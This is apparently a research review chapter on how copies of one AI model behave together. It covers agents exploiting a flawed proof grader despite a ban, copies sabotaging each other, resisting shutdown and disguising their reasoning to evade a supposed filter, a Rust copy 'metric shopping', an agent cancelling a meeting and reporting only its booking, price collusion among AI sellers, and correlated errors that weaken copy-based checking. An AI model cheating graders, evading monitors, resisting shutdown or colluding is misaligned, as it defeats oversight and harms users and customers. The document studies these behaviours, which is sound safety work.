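Even copies that read every message can fail to combine what they know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four copies that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to every copy favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were spread among the copies.

Suppose all four copies know the same three advantages of candidate A, and each also knows one advantage of candidate B that the others don't. On its own, each copy would therefore start out preferring A. Together they know four advantages of B, so B would win if all the advantages counted equally. To choose B, each copy has to mention the advantage only it knows, and the others have to take it seriously even though everyone seems to agree on A.

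A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 reached the right majority in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A coin toss for the group would have been right half the time, so for most models discussion mainly confirmed what everybody already believed. According to Anthropic, groups of people fail in the same way. The copies held different beliefs and chose badly even though they had the same goal.

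Making copies more trusting would not be a safe remedy. In a separate test, a model chose routes from the reports of four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The lies eventually contradicted the honest reports, so the model could have learned which source to ignore. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent accuracy, but the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. A copy has to judge the source, so that it believes a lone colleague with a decisive fact but doubts one that keeps being wrong.

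### A hundred copies and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind inadvertently created a case in which copies had to judge one another's conduct. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues had 100 agents collaborate on 71 mathematical problems. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core prompt, but each had a randomised mathematical persona, according to the technology site tbreak. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it and give no credit. An automated grader checked the proofs, and those that passed went into a library all the agents could read.

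After an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw that made the grader accept empty proofs. Others came across its work in the library, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, gives the shares of agents that reacted in different ways:

| Reaction | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw despite the rule | 9% |
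| Held back at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused to cheat and acted against it | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The rules of the contest gave honest agents a reason to start cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem closed permanently once any agent had a proof accepted, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to a fake one. One agent saw fakes go unpunished and concluded that the warning in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Vaid's agents concluded something similar when they saw the system accept a teammate's cheat.

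The objectors discovered the cheat by examining the library through which it had spread. They warned their peers and sent complaints to the organisers, and some stopped work in protest. One tested the flaw privately and confirmed that it worked, then posted a warning and quit without exploiting it. This agent knew how to cheat, so lack of skill can't explain its refusal. But the objectors couldn't remove false proofs or penalise anyone, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over.

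Of the 38 DeepMind agents that noticed the cheat, 14 cheated and 24 resisted, so two picked at random would have reacted alike only about half the time. Agents in Vaid's teams reacted much more uniformly, with 94 percent cheating after seeing an accepted cheat. But the studies used different models, and DeepMind's agents came across the cheat at different times and in different ways.

It isn't clear what made these copies diverge. Their personas differed from the start, and so did their histories, since some had lost problems to fake proofs and others hadn't. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the split between cheats and objectors recurred in independent runs. That makes a one-off accident unlikely, but either personas or histories could explain the split. Rerunning the contest with the agents' personas swapped would help to separate the two effects. The reactions may also be less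 settled than the table suggests, because Clark notes that some agents that had taken part in the cheating also sent the organisers proposals for fixing the flaw.

### Three copies with conflicting orders

In another of Anthropic's tests, copies had enough control over a shared server to stop one another's work, whereas the objectors in DeepMind's group could only complain. Three copies of one model, each on its own machine, had to rewrite the same program on the server. Each had a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and at first did not know about the others. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour episodes.

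Copies of every model soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work. They stopped one another's programs, cut off access to the server and disguised their own software so that the others would leave it alone. Some of the sabotage kept running without further decisions by the copy that had started it.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one copy locked the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter another way. Some episodes never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of episodes, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

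The 98 percent figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one copy won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner. A test that recorded only the final state would miss any damage the copies did before the truce.

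Many truces were still what an operator would want. The copies realised they had conflicting orders, cleaned up their sabotage, apologised in notes to one another and asked a human to decide. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, the copies settled the conflict with a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust copy looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two gave up the task their users had set, although no human had decided that the fastest version should win.

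### Whether the rivals had different goals

The copies had the same weights, and their instructions differed only in the name of a programming language, yet that difference was enough to make them work against one another. They had different goals in a narrow sense, but those goals came from the instructions. If the researchers had swapped the names, the copies would presumably have swapped sides, so the sabotage is not evidence that any of them had a lasting preference for Rust. It also doesn't establish that they had indexical goals, because "this program should be in Rust" means the same thing whichever copy has that goal.

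The test is also weak evidence of how a copy treats another copy when it knows they are the same model. One copy of Mythos Preview considered locking out the other accounts but hesitated because this might harm "real colleagues", so it may have thought its rivals were people. Copies that knew their rivals were the same model might have looked for a misunderstanding sooner, or expected the other side to fight just as hard.

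Conflicting orders may not be necessary for such a fight. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes an accident during internal use, in which faulty software started several copies in the same working folder while they were solving mathematics problems. The copies had to share files and a request limit. Many of them shut down the others' processes and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some also disguised the wording of their reasoning because they wrongly believed that a filter was scanning it for keywords and causing the shutdowns. Monitoring found only this one case, but it suggests that the language test needs a control group of three copies with the same target language, to show how much of the sabotage came from the conflicting orders and how much from sharing a server.

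Agents can also disrupt ordinary programs that are in their way. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in 268 situations where a task needed something that another task was already using, such as memory or a meeting room. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent completed its own task and made the existing one fail. In one run, an agent cancelled a team's regular meeting to free a room, then reported only that it had made the booking. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks reduced this behaviour but did not end it. Xie and colleagues distinguish such interference from evidence of a lasting aim to gain power. The same caution applies to the three copies, since persistence with their current task could be enough to explain their sabotage.

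The weights affected how the copies handled the conflict, since the same orders usually led to truces between copies of Mythos 5 but rarely between copies of Opus 4.6. To learn whether the copies had any goal beyond their orders, researchers could withdraw the orders halfway through an episode. Copies that were only following orders should then stop fighting, while copies that had come to want their own version to win might continue.

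## Experiments: collusion among copies in markets and games

A truce between copies with conflicting orders usually benefits their operators, but when the copies are competing sellers, their customers pay more. Sellers can all arrive at the same high price in three ways, which look the same to a customer. They may explicitly agree on it. In tacit collusion, they have no agreement, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. In parallel conduct, each reaches the high price by the same reasoning, without any agreement or threat.

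Researchers can intervene to tell whether sellers are colluding through explicit agreement, through the threat of retaliation, or because they reason alike. Blocking messages should undermine an explicit agreement. If researchers make one seller cut its price, sellers that rely on retaliation should cut theirs too, while sellers that reason alike may not respond. The difference also matters in court because antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

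*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) shows that parallel conduct can arise between programs that have no information that a rival exists. Each of two programs repeatedly charges a high or a low price and tracks its average earnings from each. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, with the low price as defection.

Two identical programs without randomness always charge the same price. Neither learns what it could earn by undercutting the other, so both learn that the high price pays better. If the programs keep experimenting at random, each sometimes undercuts the other by chance and learns that this pays, so in the long run they don't collude, which benefits customers. Randomness breaks the symmetry, as it does in a splitting task. A little randomness may not be enough to prevent collusion, for example if the programs use it only to break ties.

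### How patient the sellers must be

The textbook condition for tacit collusion assumes $n$ sellers with the same product and the same costs. If they all charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit $\Pi$, so each earns $\Pi/n$ per period. A seller that charges slightly less wins every customer and earns almost $\Pi$ once. The others then sell at cost forever, and nobody earns anything. If a seller values a dollar of next period's profit at $\delta$ dollars today, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

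$$\frac{\Pi/n}{1-\delta} \ge \Pi, \qquad \text{so } \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Collusion requires the discount factor $\delta$ to be at least 2/3 with three sellers and 7/8 with eight. It gets harder as sellers join, because each seller's share of the profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same.

If all the sellers run the same policy on the same inputs, no seller can undercut alone. Suppose that when one copy cuts its price, all the others make the same cut at the same moment with probability $p$, and otherwise none do. The cut then earns $\Pi/n$ with probability $p$ and $\Pi$ with probability $1-p$, so the condition becomes

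$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n-p(n-1)}$$

With eight sellers, the required discount factor falls from 0.875 at $p=0$ to 0.78 at $p=0.5$ and 0.41 at $p=0.9$. At $p=1$ it is zero, so even sellers that place no weight on future profits should keep the price up.

This applies only to copies that treat their own choice as evidence about the others' choices, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A copy that takes its rivals' prices as given still needs a discount factor of at least $1-1/n$ to sustain collusion, and if it decides to undercut, the other copies do too. A company that writes one pricing policy for all the sellers avoids this problem because it can choose the monopoly price for everyone.

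### Anthropic's two games

Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, apparently all copies of one model. They paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings.

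The minimum prices were an explicit agreement, but the matching prices are harder to interpret. Identical sellers also charge identical prices under perfect competition, so telling collusion from competition depends on how high the prices were, which Anthropic doesn't report. Anthropic describes the matching prices as collusion, which may well be right, but it doesn't report whether the agents would have punished a seller that undercut them. It also doesn't compare the copies with a group of different models.

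In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Acting alike hurt the copies themselves here, whereas in the other game it hurt customers. Similarity alone therefore doesn't make copies good at colluding, because whatever leads one to cheat can lead them all to cheat.

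### From two sellers to five

The first research on language models as sellers used copies of the same model. In 2024, as Lee recounts, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed GPT-4 agents in a two-seller market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw past prices and kept short notes. Without communicating, the agents soon raised prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected the size of the increase. In their notes, the agents expressed concern about price wars, which suggests they feared retaliation, although a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

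In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of market with two to five copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ran each market ten times.

| Copies | Periods until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Excess over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
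| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | never | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues put the excess at only 11 percent for four copies and 3 percent for five, because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table recalculates it from their demand formula. On this measure, four copies overcharged by as much as two did. Three charged exactly what a monopolist would, though 2.00 is also an obvious round number. (The price for five copies is the average of the lowest price in the final period.)

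Adding copies made collusion slower and less stable but did not bring prices down to the competitive level. The prompts set a discount factor of 0.95, well above the textbook minimum of 0.8 for five sellers, so impatience can't explain why five copies never settled on a price. Sellers who meet that minimum can sustain a high price, but they still have to converge on the same one.

Keppo and colleagues then gave two sellers different instructions or information. When one was told to pursue only immediate profit, the excess fell from 22 to 10 percent. When one was not shown its rival's past prices, the excess fell to 7 percent. Pairing the model with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model left the excess at 21 percent, although prices took more than twice as long to settle. In these markets, different contexts weakened collusion more than different weights did.

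### The same market with copies and with mixed models

Lee comes closest to isolating the effect of sellers using the same model, by keeping the market fixed and changing only the mix of models. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating, and Lee ran each mix 20 times. The models were the cheapest from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. Lee's collusion index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

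| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average, including three mixes not in the table, and markets of copies scored 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average market of copies, and that result is borderline after correction for testing seven mixes. Which models took part mattered more than whether they were the same. GPT's score was negative because its copies drifted to prices so high that customers left, not because they competed.

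The copies were most clearly alike in their opening prices. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices usually fell over the next 30 periods and then mostly stopped moving. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. For Claude agents, the figure was 18 percent. The agents' habit of keeping their prices unchanged therefore probably did more to keep prices up than threats of retaliation did.

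In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller started at a price of 3.00 and stayed there. Each earned less than half the competitive profit. Sellers that were successfully coordinating to raise profits would have charged less. In their notes, the copies described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium. This looks like parallel conduct, and it hurt the sellers as well as the customers.

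A seller that rarely retaliates is fairly safe among copies with the same habit, but other models can undercut it. In mixed markets, Gemini agents kept the price up, while DeepSeek agents priced slightly below them, earned more, and took much of the benefit.

### Choosing quantities

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines the price. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes a market of five firms, all run by GPT-4. The copies colluded even though they chose different outputs and won different market shares. The price stayed above the competitive level, mainly because the leading firms produced less, and every firm earned at least the competitive profit.

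Some collusion requires the sellers to behave differently. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Lee summarises, two firms run by OpenAI models could each sell two products. Each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, which left each product with one seller. Dividing a market is a splitting task, and the firms could use their different costs to decide who should take which product. Identical firms would have needed another way to break the tie.

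*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of copies and three pairs of models from different companies in this market. According to Lee, both kinds of pair colluded to a broadly similar degree. That makes sense if the costs already determine how to divide the market, because then neither firm has to guess how the other reasons.

### Auctions with and without messages

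*Collusion in auctions* can be quite open when agents can chat. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulation in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, with instructions to maximise profit and no suggestion that they coordinate. Agents proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. Another model reviewed the logs for illegal conduct and gave a score of 7 or more out of 10 in 19 to 75 percent of games, depending on the model. Some games included messages from different models, so sellers don't have to be copies to make explicit agreements.

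Copies might bid alike even without exchanging messages. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this can cost an auction's seller money. Suppose two bidders each offer a random amount between 0 and 1, and the higher bid wins. The winning bid averages 2/3 if the bids are independent, but only 1/2 if they are always equal. Each bidder's record looks the same in both cases, so an auditor who examines one bidder at a time can't detect the loss.

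Xu and colleagues tested 20 models in simulated auctions, each with three different prompts. They removed the part of each bid that visible features of the order could explain and compared what remained. At a temperature of 0.3, the correlation was 0.053 between two agents running the same model and 0.0001 between agents running different ones. Shared weights therefore made bids move together only slightly, and at a temperature of 1 the researchers could no longer detect the effect.

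### Playing against oneself

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public goods game to test whether copies behave differently when they believe they are facing copies, which the market experiments don't show. In each of 20 rounds, each player got 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, each contributed point returned 0.8 to the player who gave it, so each player earned more by keeping everything, although their combined total was highest if both gave everything.

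In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Each model's prompt identified its opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the model's own name. The table shows how using the model's own name changed the average contribution per round when both players had the same instruction.

| Model | Prioritise collective welfare | Maximise own payoff |
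|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 |

Models with the selfish instruction gave more when they thought they were playing themselves, and models with the collective instruction gave less. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have assumed their opponent was as capable as they were, an idea that occasionally appears in the models' reasoning. A selfish model might then expect its copy to match its generosity, while a cooperative one might become wary of a clever opponent.

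The effect depended heavily on the set-up. In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and no longer asked for reasoning. The average changes were then at most 1.3 points, compared with up to 4.2 in the first experiment.

Only the third experiment used real copies, with four in each game. Under the collective instruction, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named their opponents, whereas the model had given less earlier. Copies of Qwen3 instructed to be selfish also gave more, while copies of Llama 4 with the same instruction gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. The reversal could come from the larger group, the new wording or the copies' responses to one another.

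None of these experiments measures the effect of the players actually being copies of the same model. The first two compare beliefs about an opponent that was in fact a different model, and the third compares beliefs among players that were always copies. To separate the effect of being copies from the effect of believing it, researchers would need to test both copies and different models, each with and without the model's name in the prompt. The results fit the earlier finding that information about an identical partner can either help or harm coordination.

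### Whether divergence weakens collusion

Divergence has weakened collusion in some experiments and only changed its form in others. Prices fell when sellers differed in patience or in what they could see, but stayed high when copies took different roles in the Cournot market. The pricing experiments do not show what happens when copies have the same instructions but different histories.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, gave copies different histories in a game that did not involve a market. Two copies checked each other's work. The rules let them accept it only after reading a complete log, but the log was too long to send. A reward favoured acceptance, and many pairs learned to accept short summaries instead. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models, then wiped one copy's memory and stopped the reward. The copy without a memory never accepted the other's work, while its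 partner went on accepting in 56 to 99 percent of its decisions, depending on the model. Both copies had the same weights, so the difference came from their histories.

Replacing a copy did not work as well while the reward continued. With GPT-6-Luna, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both copies started afresh. Across all pairings with a newcomer from a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. A partner with a clean history, or with different weights, can therefore learn to collude if the reward continues.

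The copies could not both obey the rule and accept correct work, so "collusion" is a strong word for what they did. Cahyono considers the behaviour a reasonable adaptation at first and sees its persistence as the problem. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and an auction, but neither could test persistence because fresh agents did not compete either, which left no competitive behaviour to return to.

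A better market experiment would separately vary the sellers' weights, their histories and what they know about one another. It would also make one seller undercut the others partway through, to see whether the others retaliate. Each of these studies covers only part of that design.

### Remedies

A written ban on collusion has had mixed results. It brought no reliable improvement in the Cournot market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Keppo and colleagues found that instructing copies of GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion cut the average price from 2.31 to 1.04. This was just above the cost of 1.00 and well below the competitive price, so the copies gave up profits that ordinary competitors would have earned. The experiment had only five runs, and the researchers point out that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction.

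Enforcement worked better in the Cournot market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published rules and penalties, then used software to check market results for signs of coordination and apply the penalties. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. The system did not change the firms' decisions directly, so the improvement came from the incentives and the public rules.

Cahyono's penalties were less reliable. Deducting 10 points for accepting work without the full log had no significant effect on any of the three models. Adding a message that named the violation cut collusion from 83 to 19 percent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100 percent to 82 and 86 percent with the other two. After the reward had stopped, wiping both copies' memories ended collusion in every pair, but deleting only part of their memories often didn't. When Cahyono removed the original cause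 of the collusion by letting the copies send complete logs, they rejected nearly all the faulty work he planted, even without a penalty.

Collusion can also be hard to detect. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitors can't detect collusion among pricing agents by reading their written reasoning. Xu and colleagues show that comparing pairs of bidders can reveal coordination that doesn't show in individual records, but honest bidders' bids may also be correlated. In a real auction for the right to build blocks on the Ethereum network, many pairs of bids were strongly correlated, partly because one operator often ran several bidders.

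Xu and colleagues propose counting how many independent decision-makers a market has. When they grouped 40 bidding identities under 23 operators, their measure of market concentration more than tripled. Those bidders did not run language models, so this count remains untested for separate firms that use copies of the same model.

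## Experiments: one copy checking another

In Cahyono's experiment, paired copies approved each other's work because a reward favoured approval. Even without such a reward, a second copy is usually a weaker check than an independent reviewer of equal ability, because it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

### The joint-miss formula

Suppose two checkers each miss a share $q$ of the errors in some work, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses. If $r$ is 0, one checker's miss says nothing about the other's. If $r$ is 1, they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

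$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

If each checker misses 20 percent of the errors ($q = 0.2$) and their misses are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), 4 percent of the errors get past both. If the correlation is $r = 0.6$, the share that gets past both rises to $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.16$, or 13.6 percent. The second checker then catches only 32 percent of the errors the first one missed, compared with 80 percent if it were independent.

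In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) attributes the correlation to some errors being harder for a model to notice than others. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a copy misses a particular error, so that $q$ is the average of $\alpha$ over all errors. Two copies that sample independently both miss that error with probability $\alpha^2$, and the average of $\alpha^2$ is $q^2$ plus the variance of $\alpha$. The correlation is this variance divided by $q(1-q)$. The copies' misses can be correlated without any communication between them because the same errors are hard for both.

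For more than two copies, $q$ and $r$ are no longer enough to determine the share of errors that every copy misses. The table shows this share when $q$ is 0.2. The last two columns both use an $r$ of 0.6 but assume different blind spots. In one, difficulty varies smoothly from error to error, following a formula from Han. In the other, every copy always misses the same 13 percent of errors and has an 8 percent chance of missing each of the rest.

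| Copies | Independent misses | Difficulty varies smoothly | 13% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

Extra copies help less and less because each new one sees only the errors that all the others missed. They can also do harm, since each may reject some correct work.

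Han's results are theoretical, so the real values of $q$ and $r$ have to be measured. Han recommends measuring them on the model's own errors. A checker that catches most errors in general may still miss those of a writer that is a copy of the same model, because whatever misled the writer can mislead the checker too.

The agreement rate between copies is a poor substitute for $r$, because it also counts cases where both are right. Two independent checkers that each miss 20 percent of errors give the same verdict on 68 percent of them.

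### How often models make the same mistakes

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which several copies of each of 15 small models estimated quantities. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors of any two copies were essentially uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging many copies therefore removes the random scatter but leaves the average error, which all the copies share.

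Different models also shared much of that average error. The correlation between two models was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme answers. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared the wrong answers of over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60 percent of the time. Random picks would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

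A third is easy to exceed, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often because that option was attractive. Shared errors make a second opinion less useful, whatever their cause. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

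In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models' answers overlap than their accuracy would predict. Among 130 models, this excess overlap grew with ability. If the trend continued, the most capable models, which people most want as checkers, would also be the least independent.

Current models fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, close to the factor of about 7.4 that the joint-miss formula gives for $q = 0.08$. By the formula for the effective number of copies, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent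 judges. The errors of five much weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.20.

Part of the 0.56 could come from mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong label makes every judge that answered correctly look wrong at once. This matters more for judges that make few errors of their own. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the weaker models, but the effect on the strong ones could be larger.

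Panels of different models provide less evidence than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine got the same 51 questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time.

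Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement among AI agents as a possible warning sign, especially in unusual cases. Kohli's figures support giving unanimous agreement less weight, but not distrusting it altogether. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, well above their overall rate.

Copies of one model probably share more errors than different models do, but the size of the gap varies. For models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same small model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But when they compared families more broadly, errors were more correlated within families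 than between them on one dataset and less correlated on another.

### Quality, shared beliefs and favouritism

Many companies use a model to judge other models' answers. When such a judge scores its own answers, it may rate them highly because they are better. It may also make the same factual mistake when scoring as it did when answering, and so miss the error. Or it may favour an answer because the answer is its own. Only the last is favouritism, although the second can do as much damage.

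Early research often couldn't separate these causes. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models can recognise their own news summaries, and that models better at this also favoured their own summaries more. This suggested that a copy might recognise another copy's work and judge it more leniently.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran this study and three others with a better control. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still chose its own. They then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and repeated the comparison. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its mistakes came from the difficulty of the question rather than a bias toward its own answers.

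On average, this confusion accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained. In one test, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answer 43.5 percent of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' bad answers. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5 percent of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. The models tested here are old and mostly small.

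*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ten newer models and removed writing style as a factor by having each model pick 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten models then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Overall self-preference disappeared after the researchers corrected for quality and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

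The bias returned when the researchers added labels. Judges scored selections labeled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher than those labeled as the work of "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges favored the selections labeled as their own. An operator can avoid this bias by not telling the checker who did the work.

Hiding the author doesn't remove shared false beliefs, however. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check answers to questions about medical images, again without naming the author. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after a correction for how convincing each model's errors were in general. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that model judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family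 by about as much, and revealing who wrote each answer made little difference.

The tasks differ, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with those of Chae and colleagues. A model that wrongly believes a medical claim will both write it and approve it, whereas a list of story elements contains no claims that could be false. Shared beliefs would explain both results without favouritism. Familiar wording might also contribute. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that some studies link self-preference to how probable the judging model finds the text.

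Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, marking answers without a key, judged 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51 percent. This correlation doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores.

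### What a fresh context buys

A copy that reviews work in a new conversation doesn't have the writer's conversation history. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action both in the conversation that produced it and in a new one. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve an insecure change to a program when they reviewed it in the original conversation.

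The models were also worse at telling good code from bad when they rated it in the original conversation. In a new conversation, correct code got a higher rating than incorrect code about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the model rated its code in a later turn, and to 89 percent when it did so in the same reply. The bias was weaker for code from another model, so a test that uses ready-made examples will overestimate how well a model reviews its own work.

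Telling a model that it had written an action made little difference here, but labels clearly shifted scores in Chae and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that their judges were rating matters of taste, and a label can influence those ratings more than ratings of security or correctness.

A fresh context may not help a copy find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in four ways. The same model had written them, and each contained five planted errors. The last column is the F1 score, which combines the other two.

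| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy, sees only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Writer, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh copy, also sees the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Writer, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh copy's only significant advantage was over the writer's second review. Compared with the writer's first review, it found no more errors but raised fewer false alarms. The first version of Song's paper claimed a wider advantage, but the revision withdrew that claim after a check of the records. The copies also reviewed in different languages, which could have affected the automatic scoring.

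The copy that saw the original request seemed to do worse than the one that saw only the work, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. But without the request, a reviewer can't check whether the work provides what the user wanted.

Giving a copy a different role or method seems to help even less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies different strategies for competition mathematics, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, to try to make their errors less alike. This did not improve the results of a vote. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that judges using different prompt formats made errors as strongly correlated as those of judges using the same format. A copy given a different role attends to different things but still relies on the same knowledge.

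### A copy or a different model

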